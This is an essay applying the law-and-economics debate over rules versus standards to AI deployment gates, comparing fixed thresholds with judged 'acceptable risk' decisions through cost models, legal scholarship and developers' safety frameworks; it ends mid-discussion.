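# Rules versus Standards in Law and Economics, Applied to AI Deployment Gates

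## Rules, standards and deployment gates

A legislature that wants people to drive more slowly can ban speeds above 55 miles per hour, or it can ban "excessive speed" and let a court decide afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses this example to distinguish two kinds of legal command. The numerical limit is a rule, and the ban on excessive speed is a standard. Scholars in law and economics, the field that studies laws through their costs and their effects on behaviour, have long asked which kind costs less and which guides conduct better.

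AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to release a model. A company, or a government with authority over it, could write "no release if the model scores above X on test Y" or "no release unless the risk is acceptable". Either sentence would govern a deployment gate, a point at which someone decides whether an AI system gets a wider release, more users, more autonomy or a new setting. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the AI company Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. That reason is much closer to a standard such as "excessive speed" than to a rule such as "55 miles per hour".

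### Timing, detail and strictness

Lawyers have used "rule" and "standard" loosely, and Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that most dictionaries define each in terms of the other. He distinguishes them only by when someone decides their content. For a rule, someone does so before the regulated party acts, which leaves only facts to check. A standard states the criterion in general terms, and someone decides its content when judging the case. (Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that industry bodies publish.) In Kaplow's water pollution example, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and a court decides later which ones those are. When the people at a deployment gate apply a standard by weighing all the evidence, they make a judged decision.

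The field took a while to arrive at this definition. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) was an early economic treatment of the question, and Kaplow credits them and the law professor Colin Diver with many of the points about how the form of a law affects legal costs and behaviour. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver asked how precise the rules of government agencies ought to be, and divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned shares, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the conduct the policymaker wanted.

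Diver's example was the retirement of airline pilots. A regulator could ground every commercial pilot at age sixty, as American aviation rules then did. It could ground any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that determine whom to ground by combining factors such as age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure and eyesight. The age limit is easy to understand, but in Diver's view it will undoubtedly ground many pilots who should go on flying. The tables may separate dangerous pilots from safe ones quite well, but they are laborious to use. The "unreasonable risk" standard is short and appears close to the regulator's purpose, but people will interpret it differently.

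With Kaplow's definition in hand, one can see that two things vary at once across Diver's versions. The birthday and the tables are both rules, because the regulator has settled everything in advance, although the birthday takes one line and the tables might fill a book. Detail is therefore a separate matter from timing. People tend to assume that a standard must be the subtler instrument, since a judge can in principle consider anything. Kaplow's reply is that judges don't. In an ordinary negligence case over modest stakes nobody commissions a stack of expert studies, and tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if someone simply asked it what a given taxpayer ought to pay. Both forms can be simple or detailed, and the same holds at a gate:

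| | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (content comes before the act) | Pilots retire at 60. A model that scores above X on test Y stays in. | Tables of age, experience and medical readings decide who flies. A schedule of many tests, with different cut-offs for different users and safeguards, decides the release. |
| Standard (content comes with the judgment) | A doctor talks to the pilot for ten minutes and decides whether the risk is unreasonable. An executive reads a summary and decides whether the risk is acceptable. | A panel goes through the pilot's whole record and health before deciding. Reviewers go through each threat and each safeguard before deciding. |

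Developers do make detailed decisions based on judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers of its models, devotes more than sixty pages to the danger that a model with a lot of access might act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic breaks the case into eight claims, several with sub-claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has thought of the relevant threats.

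Strictness is a further distinction, easily confused with timing in arguments about AI because a "hard" threshold sounds like a strict one. A speed limit of 90 miles per hour is as much a rule as a limit of 20, and X can be set so high that every model passes or so low that none does. A nervous reviewer applying a standard of "acceptable risk" may stop more models than any number the company would have agreed to write down. Choosing a rule or a standard doesn't settle how often models are wrongly approved or blocked, which is an empirical question.

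### Where the criteria for AI are written

For the most capable models, most of the criteria are in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on how they test these models and what must hold before release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The evaluation group METR compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Nine also set conditions for halting deployment, and all twelve provide for their own revision. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement,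 comply with" and publish one, though it leaves the developer to define the thresholds.

Almost none of these criteria is a pure rule or a pure standard. Kaplow treats the distinction as one of degree, with a law becoming more rule-like the more guidance it gives in advance, for example through a partial list or a set of stated factors. This depends on what people know about the law's content beforehand, whatever its wording. If everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on "hazardous substances" works almost exactly as a rule would. Diver makes a similar point about pilots. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague wording would be as transparent as an explicit age limit.

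A rule can also come to work like a standard, and for AI this is probably the more important case. A company can write down a threshold and still leave most of its content to the people who apply it. Anthropic's policy once had a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then, applying the written threshold was much more like judging "excessive speed" under a standard.

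A developer may combine a threshold with a standard that applies once a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, citing flexibility, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July shows how closely a policy can combine rules and standards. The threshold for automated AI research counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It also counts as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.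 These conditions contain numbers, but no instrument can measure directly whether they are met. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic recommends that any developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and lists the safeguards that such an argument will probably need. Diver was sceptical of lists like this. He thought that adding "age, physical condition, mental alertness" to an unreasonable-risk test gives pilots little more guidance unless someone states what the terms mean and how much weight each one carries.

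Writers on AI regulation usually speak of "rule-based" and "principle-based" approaches. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle, and a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol as an example of a rule. It places the two on a spectrum of specificity and adds that the right point can differ between requirements and change over time. This spectrum doesn't separate how detailed a requirement is from when its content is decided. That is mostly harmless, since a more specific requirement tends to settle more in advance. But the spectrum has no obvious place for a sixty-page judged decision, which is about as detailed as anything in the field and settles very little beforehand.

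### From courts to gates

Applying the legal theory to deployment gates requires a counterpart for each of its parts. The lawmaker becomes whoever writes the gate's criterion, such as a company's board or a regulator. The court becomes whoever decides at the gate, and the penalty becomes delay or refusal. The act becomes the developer's work before the decision, including how it trains the model, how thoroughly it tests, what filters it builds against dangerous requests, and how well it guards the model from theft. A criterion can shape this work, and whoever decides at the gate judges it. The release is what the gate permits, but it can't be the act being judged because it hasn't happened yet.

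The criterion's content can therefore be decided at three different times. Suppose the worry is that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon.

- Before development, the company fixes a cut-off on a particular test of biological knowledge, and its engineers know from the start what they have to stay under or guard against.
- At the gate, the company has written only "acceptable risk". The engineers build the model and its filters, and the people who decide then look at the results and settle what "acceptable" means for this model.
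- After harm, the model is already out, somebody has used it in an attack, and a court hearing a claim for damages decides what a careful developer would have done.

A judged decision at a gate is the middle case, because it comes after the work, as a court's verdict does, but before any harm. It is therefore not a form of liability. Kaplow's 1992 analysis concerns standards applied to past conduct, and he later noted that it needs changes where the adjudicator rules on future conduct, as in granting licences. Accuracy then matters more, because the outcome directly determines what happens next, and it may matter less whether people learned the details of the law in advance. A reviewer who misreads "acceptable" releases a harmful model or blocks a harmless one, whereas a court that misreads "excessive" gets the fine wrong for a drive that is already over. A separate literature covers the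 choice between controlling a danger beforehand and imposing liability for harm afterwards, and in it Posner singles out Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

Gates also differ from ordinary law in who judges. Legislatures write speed limits, courts apply them, and drivers have to obey. At many gates one company does all of this. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. As a check, the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends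 heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Outside reviewers must also comment if a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions.

American federal policy has so far not changed this arrangement. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to bring in outsiders through required testing and auditing, and through evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei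 is one of the two people who now make the decisions at its deployment gates.

The theory still applies to gates. Kaplow observed that the benefits of more detailed rules matter inside firms as well, and a company choosing between a cut-off and "acceptable risk" for its own staff faces a choice similar to a legislature's. But the uncertainty falls on different people. A driver cannot ask the judge in advance what "excessive" will mean, whereas an engineer can at least try asking the chief executive what risk is acceptable. The public and rival companies have to wait for the decision.

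The other departure is that every case at a gate gets a judgment. Few drivers ever explain their speed to a court, so courts have to decide what "excessive" means for only a small fraction of journeys. Every model needs somebody's approval to pass a gate, and under a standard the approver has to work out what the standard means each time, which bears directly on Kaplow's comparison of costs. Developers can spread some of this work across models. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, not with each release, and expects to analyse similar models together. A model released between reports needs a separate published analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than the models already covered, and Anthropic again has to judge whether it is.

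## Choosing by how often a criterion will be used

Kaplow argues that neither form is better in general. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to use, so the choice depends mainly on how often people will use it. Kaplow gives the disposal of chemicals as an example. Many small businesses, such as dry cleaners and garages, regularly dispose of the same few liquids. If the law only forbids "hazardous" disposal, each business has to find out for itself what a solvent does to groundwater. Most will not manage it, and courts will have to examine the same chemistry in case after case. An agency can save them this work by doing the research once and publishing a list of permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone handles, the same research may be wasted, because most of the situations it covers may never arise. The lawmaker does better to forbid hazardous disposal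 of that chemical in general terms and leave the details to be settled when a case arises.

### The three cases

An appendix to the 1992 article turns this into arithmetic. Kaplow compares the two forms through the costs that differ between them:

- *k* is the specification cost, the extra effort of working out and writing down a rule in advance. The lawmaker pays it once.
- *c* is the extra cost to one person of finding out what a standard requires, compared with looking up a rule.
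- *e* is the extra cost of one court case under a standard, where the court has to settle the content of the law as well as the facts.
- *n* is the number of people who do the thing in question, and *p* is the probability that any one of them causes harm and ends up in court.

The result depends on who learns the law before acting. The table uses invented figures: 10,000 dry cleaners, a specification cost of $1 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in court, and $20,000 of extra court work per case.

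| Who learns the law before acting | A rule costs more if | With the invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, under either form | k > npe | $1.0m against $0.2m: the standard is cheaper |
| Everybody, under both forms | k > nc + npe | With c at $150, $1.0m against $1.7m: the rule is cheaper |
| Everybody under a rule, nobody under a standard | k > I + npe | With I at $1.3m, $1.0m against $1.5m: the rule is cheaper |

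If nobody learns the law, people behave the same under a rule as under a standard. Ten dry cleaners end up in court either way, and a rule saves only the court's extra work on those ten cases. If everybody learns the law under both forms, their behavior is again the same. But under a standard, all 10,000 dry cleaners pay for advice or testing that a rule would have made unnecessary, and the $1.5 million total is far more than the courts spend.

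Only the rule changes what people do when they would read a list but would not pay a lawyer to predict what a court will call hazardous. Kaplow therefore adds a term, *I*, for the value of better-informed conduct. In the table, *I* is the $1.5 million of damage avoided minus the total that the dry cleaners spend on reading the list, at $20 each. Some of the gain comes from people who stop doing harm they hadn't known about, and some from people who start using a harmless method they had avoided out of caution. A standard may fail to produce this gain even if courts apply it with great subtlety, because that subtlety affects conduct only as far as people can predict it.

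Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), finds the premise of this last case plausible, since a lawyer can look up a rule in the code but has to study past decisions to predict how a court will apply a standard. He adds that a real population will include all three sorts of people, so a lawmaker also needs to know how many there are of each.

Even with the same chemicals and the same ten court cases, either a rule or a standard can be cheaper. Which one is cheaper depends on the number of court cases if dry cleaners don't read the law, and mostly on the number of dry cleaners if they do.

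### Precedent and the cost of delay

The inequality for fully informed people assumes that every court starts afresh. Usually, a court that decides what "hazardous" means for some solvent largely settles the question for later courts and other dry cleaners. Kaplow treats precedent as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partly. Both *c* and *e* then shrink without any action by a legislature. Even an enforcement agency's public statement about how it reads the law has some of this effect.

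Kaplow argues that rules are still useful even if a standard would turn into one by itself. Somebody has to work out the content in any case, and until they do, everyone goes without guidance. Lawyers can identify an important open question years or decades before a court answers it. The main argument for waiting is that the lawmaker may learn more about the right answer or how much the question matters. But many courts that finally set a precedent know little more than the lawmaker could have known at the start. Waiting for a suitable dispute is also a poor way to do research, because it yields facts from only one or a few cases, while a study could cover the whole field.

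### A gate that judges every model

Kaplow's model contains no deployment gates. The version that follows is an adaptation for illustration, with made-up dollar figures.

In ordinary law *p* is small, so a standard's costs fall mostly on the people who try to predict the court. Since every model at a gate gets a judgment, *p* is 1 there and *npe* becomes *ne*. If the developer's engineers inform themselves under either form, a rule is worth writing when

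k < n(c + e),

where *n* is the number of times the developer will use the criterion.

In the biological weapons example, writing a rule requires the company to hire biologists to design a test, try the test on people and models, and argue about where to set the cut-off. Suppose this costs $3 million more than writing "acceptable risk". Under the standard, each release costs an extra $200,000 in engineers' time, spent working out what the reviewers will want, and an extra $300,000 in reviewers' time, spent deciding what "acceptable" means for this model. Then c + e is $500,000, and the rule is cheaper if it will be used for more than six releases. If only one release in a hundred led to a judgment, as might happen under a law that courts apply only after harm, the rule would need about fifteen releases to break even, so judging every release favors rules.

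This may overstate the case for a rule, because Kaplow's caveat about licences applies here too. He says the difference between settling the content early and settling it late "may be moot" if people get a definite answer before they act. A model that has failed its review does no harm to the public, whether the criterion was a rule or a standard. A rule still saves effort by deciding a whole class of cases at once instead of going over the same question repeatedly, and the criterion may also affect earlier work. In the example, the $200,000 for engineers counts only if they would use the criterion while building the model. If they first hear of it when the model is finished, the comparison is between *k* and *ne*, and the rule needs ten uses instead of six.

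Precedent also weakens the case for the rule. A company that writes down its reasons for each release can reuse them, which makes later judgments cheaper. Suppose the extra cost of each judgment starts at $500,000 and falls by $100,000 with each release until it levels off at $100,000. The standard then takes twenty releases, rather than six, to cost as much as the rule. On these figures, a company that expects a dozen releases should keep the standard and record its reasons carefully.

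That holds only while the old reasons still fit the new models. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent* (1976), treat a body of precedents as a stock of capital that depreciates as conditions change in ways the judges did not foresee. A company's file of past decisions would depreciate similarly. A decision that a chatbot was acceptable because it could only answer questions offers little help in judging a model that can order laboratory supplies.

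### When the criterion expires

A written rule has the same weakness. Schuett and colleagues give it as the main drawback of specific rules for AI, which offer more certainty and are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated. In the adapted model, a rule's number of uses is the number of decisions per year, *r*, multiplied by the criterion lifetime, *L*, which is how many years the rule stays usable before technical change forces a rewrite. The test becomes

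k < rL(c + e).

Dividing both sides by *L* gives an annual comparison. A rule costs k/L per year, because the company has to rewrite it every *L* years, and a standard costs r(c + e) per year.

If a rule lasts one year, whether it is cheaper than a standard depends on how many releases go through the gate. A company that releases two flagship models a year spends $3 million on the rule and saves $1 million by using it twice, so it should have kept the standard. If the same company puts twenty minor updates a year through the gate, at the same cost per judgment, the rule saves $10 million.

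Assuming equal costs favors the rule, though, since reviewers can presumably judge a minor update faster than a new flagship. The next table sets the extra cost of judging an update at $150,000 and keeps the flagship's at $500,000 and the specification cost at $3 million.

| Criterion lifetime | Two flagships a year | Twenty minor updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Rule saves $0.5m: keep the standard | Rule saves $1.5m: keep the standard |
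| 1 year | Rule saves $1m: keep the standard | Rule saves $3m: break-even |
| 2 years | Rule saves $2m: keep the standard | Rule saves $6m: write the rule |
| 4 years | Rule saves $4m: write the rule | Rule saves $12m: write the rule |

The rule has to last three years to pay for itself on flagships and one year on updates. If judging an update costs only $50,000 extra, the rule has to last three years for updates too, because they are then ten times as frequent as flagships but a tenth as expensive to judge. So besides counting releases, a company needs to know roughly what each judgment costs and, above all, how long its criteria last, which it should measure rather than assume.

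The economists of law who have taken expiry most seriously are Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2004). They treat detail as a dial instead of a choice between two forms. A lawmaker picks a level of specificity *s* to maximise

N·V(s, ω) − F(s) − N·C(s),

where *N* is how often courts apply the law, *V* is its value per application, ω is the rate at which it becomes obsolete, *F* is the fixed cost of making it, and *C* is the cost of judging one case. (Their full model has further variables inside *F* and *C*.) More detail raises the value of the law and the cost of making it, and it lowers the cost of judging. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the last bit costs as much to write as it is worth over all *N* applications. This is the comparison of *k* with n(c + e) again, made one clause at a time.

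In this model, more frequent use raises the best level of detail, and faster obsolescence lowers it. When both increase, the net effect depends on their relative size. Fon and Parisi are describing a fast-growing area of law, where the number of cases rises while the circumstances they involve keep changing. AI releases would fit that description well.

For evidence, they count the articles in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 has 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the law of accidents and other wrongful harm. They attribute the small number to the industrial revolution, which had made older lists of specific wrongs obsolete and would soon have made new ones obsolete too. The German code of 1900 has 30 articles on torts, and a draft European code of 2004 has 62. They suggest that the kinds of accidents were changing more slowly by 2004. Property law grew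 from 194 articles in the French code to 278 in the Italian code of 1865 and 442 in the German code, as the upheaval after feudalism settled.

The pattern fits the model, but it is a weak test. The number of articles is a crude measure of detail, and Fon and Parisi judge the rates of change from historical narrative, after seeing the counts. Contract law doesn't fit the pattern, since Germany and Italy have fewer articles than France. Fon and Parisi explain this differently, arguing that France already had a settled commercial tradition while the other two countries were using their codes to unify diverse ones. The codes are evidence that lawmakers may have behaved as the theory recommends, but they can't establish that the resulting laws were cheaper or better.

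The model also implies that laws that are hard to amend should contain less detail, because every change to a civil code has to fit with the rest of the code. A company can usually amend its own policy much more easily, which favours rules. If it already has the test and the staff, a second edition of the biological rule might cost $1 million instead of $3 million, and would then break even after two flagship releases.

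Fon and Parisi also conclude that specialised courts call for more detailed laws, because they assume that detail saves a specialist more work than it saves a generalist. Reviewers at a gate are specialists, but the opposite seems at least as likely there, since an expert who can quickly see whether a biological risk is acceptable needs a list less than a generalist does.

Nobody knows how long a criterion will last when writing it, and the cost of writing it can't be recovered if it is soon obsolete. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004) compares lawmaking to other irreversible investments. When future benefits are uncertain, waiting can be worthwhile, even though it means forgoing some benefits. For example, the rule for the minor-updates gate costs $3 million to write and saves $3 million a year. Suppose it is equally likely to last three months or twenty-one, depending on whether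 a new way of training models catches on. The average is one year, so writing the rule today breaks even. If the company waits three months, it will know which case it is in, and it can write the rule only if eighteen months of use remain. The rule would then save $4.5 million for $3 million. Since this case has a probability of one half, waiting is worth $750,000 on average.

Rules can still be worth having in a fast-changing field, though the prospect of change makes them less valuable. Kaplow points out that legislatures and agencies keep revising tax codes and environmental regulations, which are among the most detailed laws there are, and that people benefit from the guidance in the meantime. A standard can change without anyone rewriting it, but people then have to predict the change as well as the law. And when a development is so large that everyone can see the old criterion no longer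 fits, they can also see that the rule should be updated.

### Counting uses

So far *n* has been the number of release decisions, which is easy to count but usually too low. Kaplow warns against judging how often a law matters by the number of reported cases. A rule may lead many people to comply at very little cost, and none of them will appear before a judge. Cases may also be few because harm is rare or hard to detect, and because most disputes are settled. Counting cases can also overstate how often a rule would be useful. Courts hear many negligence cases, but some kinds consist of one-off situations that no lawmaker could sensibly have provided for.

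The equivalent of compliance at a gate is the work that comes before the decision. While a flagship model is in development, its engineers choose which scientific papers to leave out of the training data, how readily the model should refuse questions about pathogens, whether customers may retrain it, and how to guard the file that contains it. Each choice depends partly on what the gate will require. It is therefore better to count design choices and formal decisions separately. With *m* choices that each cost an extra *c* under a standard, and *n* decisions that each cost an extra *e*, a rule is worth writing when

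k < mc + ne.

Under the earlier figures, the standard is clearly the better choice for two flagships a year and a criterion that lasts one year. Now suppose that each flagship involves thirty design choices and that engineers spend $50,000 on each, trying to guess what the reviewers will accept. This guesswork costs $3 million over the year, and the reviewers' extra work adds $600,000. The total exceeds the $3 million cost of the rule, so the rule is worth writing even for only two formal decisions.

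How many choices count as uses of a rule depends on the rule. A dry cleaner with a list of permitted disposal methods knows exactly what to do with a solvent. The rule "No release if the model scores above X on test Y" doesn't specify which papers to leave out of the training data, and the engineers may not be able to predict how any choice will affect the score. A rule that named the required filters and security measures would guide more of their work, though it would probably also go out of date sooner.

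The number of decisions a criterion governs also depends on who writes it. A company that writes a rule only for itself has to recover the whole cost from its own releases. With two flagship releases a year and a saving of $500,000 per decision, a $3 million rule would take three years to pay for itself. If one body wrote the biological rule for all twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, and each made two flagship releases a year, the rule would cover twenty-four decisions a year and pay for itself in three months. A rule that has to fit twelve companies' models would no doubt cost more to write, but even at $6 million it would pay for itself in six months.

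### Limits of the model

Kaplow compares a rule and a standard that are meant to have the same content and differ in what they cost and how well people can follow them. That is a large simplification for a deployment gate. If wrongly releasing a flagship would do $1 billion of harm, changing the chance of that mistake by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million per decision, twice the example's c + e. Whichever form leads to fewer serious mistakes could then be better at almost any frequency. The stakes also explain why a company might write sixty pages on a judgment it will use only once or twice, although Kaplow thinks it is seldom worth spending much on a judgment that affects one case and sets no precedent.

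It also matters whose costs the lawmaker counts. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of the people they regulate, which would lead them to write too few rules. A company that runs its own gate pays both the engineers and the reviewers, so it has good reason to count *k*, *c* and *e* properly. But much of *I*, the value of better-informed conduct, may go to outsiders who avoid harm, and a company looking only at its own budget will leave that out. For a similar reason, Kaplow doubts that people always spend the right amount on learning the law. They do if they pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors, but otherwise they may spend too much or too little. He also concedes that advance detail can help people evade a law, as with taxes, an effect the model leaves out.

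Eric Posner doubts that anyone could carry out the calculation. The legislature would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident both when people know the law and when they don't. Studies thorough enough to supply all these numbers would also reveal what the law ought to say, so the legislature might as well enact the rule. If it relies on rough guesses instead, it has to decide when they are good enough, which is a further question about costs, and so on without end. Posner doesn't consider this regress a decisive objection to economics, but he thinks it is harder to ignore when the point of a law's form is to save lawmakers effort.

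The objection is not very damaging, at least for the costs in the model. A company that expects either two uses or two hundred doesn't need a study to tell whether it is below or above the break-even point of six. A rough guess may well be wrong near that point, but the two forms cost nearly the same there, so the error costs little. For example, choosing the rule at five uses wastes $500,000. A rough guess can't supply the value of *I* or the difference in serious mistakes, and these may be the largest quantities at a flagship gate.

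Posner also doubts that lawmakers weigh these costs, observing that courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws and decisions. Frontier safety frameworks also look fairly similar to one another, although the companies' release schedules and budgets must differ a good deal. Posner allows that imitation might still lead to the laws Kaplow would recommend, if lawmakers revise the ones that visibly fail and copy the ones that survive, but with a lag. In AI, that lag could easily outlast the criterion.

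Posner also gives a reason to avoid standards even where cases are rare. People who can't tell what a standard requires will do whatever they think makes them look good to the person judging them. His example, from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is the Soviet campaign against imported motorcycle helmets. No law banned them, but by the early 1960s riders wore them only at night. Posner expects the same behavior, which he calls overcompliance, on a smaller scale wherever courts enforce vague standards. Kaplow reports a related result for negligence. A little extra care can make the difference between full liability and none, so uncertainty about where the line falls tends to produce too much care, although very great uncertainty can produce too little. A gate is also all-or-nothing, so engineers who don't know what the reviewers will accept may add one more filter that does nothing for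 safety, or they may decide that no filter will make any difference and build none.

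## The case for fixing criteria in advance

Criteria fixed in advance spare engineers from guessing what reviewers will accept. Advocates of rules also worry that reviewers may be biased toward approval. A company that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model has reason to want its risk judged acceptable, and the phrase "acceptable risk" is vague enough for reviewers to reach that conclusion easily.

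### Four arguments

One argument is about the work that comes before a decision:

1. A developer makes most of the choices that determine a model's safety before anyone decides on its release.
2. A criterion can affect those choices only as far as the developer can tell in advance what it requires.
3. A developer can usually tell this better from a rule than from a standard.
4. So a rule does more to make models safe before they reach the gate.

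Kaplow's *I*, the value of better-informed conduct, is the economic version of this.

Another argument is about the person who decides:

1. The people who decide at a gate often gain if the answer is yes.
2. Under a standard they choose what to count and how much it weighs, so the gain can sway them even if they are honest.
3. Under a rule they only check facts, which leaves less room for this.
4. So a rule limits how far the gain can affect the decision.

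Few people in the industry would deny that commercial pressure exists. Amodei calls a race to the bottom driven by competition "very real", though he thinks companies can counteract it by setting a good example.

The best-known legal statement of the argument is *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) by Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court. Scalia argued that a judge who bases a decision on a general rule constrains himself as well as the lower courts. He is committed to the rule even if the facts of the next case make him want the opposite result, whereas a judge who weighs all the circumstances afresh each time makes no such commitment. Scalia added that rules help judges to be brave, because they can justify an unpopular decision by pointing to a clear principle from earlier cases. Criteria fixed in advance would similarly help a safety lead who has to tell the chief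 executive that the biggest launch of the year can't go ahead.

Scalia was writing about judges with fixed salaries and life tenure, who normally gain nothing when one side wins. The people who decide at a company's deployment gate may own its shares, so they need the restraint of fixed rules more. They can also abandon those rules more easily, since they have no tradition of following precedent. Scalia conceded that courts would never eliminate tests that balance all the circumstances, and asked only that judges avoid them where they can.

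Rules also matter to people outside the company:

1. Staff, investors, regulators and the public can respond to a breach only if they recognise it.
2. To show that a company broke a standard, they need much of the evidence its reviewers had, and a reason to weigh it differently.
3. To show that it broke a rule, they need only the facts that the rule mentions.
4. So outsiders are more likely to catch a company that breaks a rule, and the company has more reason to comply.

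A precise limit on a company's internal use of a model is little easier to enforce than a vague one if no outsider can observe that use. Anyone can notice a public release, but the danger may begin earlier, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Staff might misuse a model, the model might act against its developer's intentions, or thieves might steal its weights (the numbers that make it up). METR therefore wants companies to disclose how they will handle the risks of internal use, and to protect whistleblowers much better.

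The remaining argument is about fairness:

1. Companies with similar models should have to meet similar requirements.
2. Reviewers who weigh evidence differ from one another, and may favour some companies.
3. A rule gives the same answer whoever applies it.
4. So a rule treats like cases alike more reliably.

In Diver's version, a transparent rule defines who is "similarly situated" and separates the outcome from the person deciding. He cites an Oregon case in which a court barred the state's liquor board from refusing further license applications until it wrote rules giving some content to "public interest". Scalia's example is that children will accept a ban on television for everybody, but not one that applies to a single child.

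AI companies have recently dealt with a government that had no deployment rules fixed in advance. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, and in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Other developers could only guess how the government would treat their next models.

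### Why a rule has to bind when it is wrong

All four arguments assume that people will follow a rule even when they would rather not. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained what this involves in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant puts up a "No dogs" sign because dogs annoy the customers. The sign is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a quiet guide dog that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a screaming child. If the waiter decides each time whether the dog would annoy anyone, he is acting on the reason behind the sign, and the sign itself has no effect on his decision. The sign is a rule only if it gives him a reason to turn away the quiet dog too.

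A binding rule requires people to follow it even when they believe it is wrong in the case before them. Schauer defends this by arguing that permission to depart from a rule when it is wrong amounts to permission to depart when somebody *thinks* it is wrong. Suppose that a cut-off misjudges ten models in every hundred. Reviewers with the power to overrule it might correct eight of those mistakes but also overrule it in twelve cases where it was right, leaving fourteen mistakes instead of ten. Sufficiently good reviewers would leave fewer than ten. Schauer therefore sees rules as a way of allocating power between the people who write them and the people who apply them.

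A model might score just above the threshold X at a gate while every reviewer believes that the test has picked up harmless textbook knowledge. If they release it anyway, they have treated X as advice. They may well be right about the model, but people tend to find persuasive reasons for an exception when a launch depends on one, and that is when the company needs the threshold to be binding.

Schauer allowed rules to give way in extreme cases, provided that "extreme" means much more than "wrong on this occasion". He was also unconvinced by the argument from fairness, because a rule leaves out differences that may matter and so often treats unlike cases alike. Diver gives the absurd example of a rule that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot, which officials could apply with perfect consistency. Consistency at a deployment gate is likewise of little use unless the criterion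 is related to the danger.

### What advocates would settle in advance

An early form of the idea for AI was the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes it as a promise to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. In one example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer has to make sure users cannot easily get that help. The approach was attractive partly because people who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to slow down until then.

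An if-then commitment requires safeguards before release and makes delay the default, but it can still leave important questions to judgment. In Karnofsky's example, somebody has to judge whether the model's help would be enough for a novice and whether the safeguards are still easy to get around. The commitment becomes a rule only when the developer attaches a definite test to both the "if" and the "then".

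ARI calls for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal framework and notes that principles alone rarely make useful legislative text. Its six minimum conditions mostly assign responsibilities. For example, the government would have final authority over the requirements and would check compliance itself until a market of private auditors develops. Under the condition on deployment, there would be a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model if the developer has violated clear requirements or the model poses "substantial risks to public safety". That last phrase is a standard, as is ARI's demand for "adequate" safeguards. These conditions would restrain companies and make favouritism harder, but an engineer could learn very little from them about what to build. ARI has promised a detailed proposal.

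Amodei's November essay outlines a five-part law. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in the newsletter post *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

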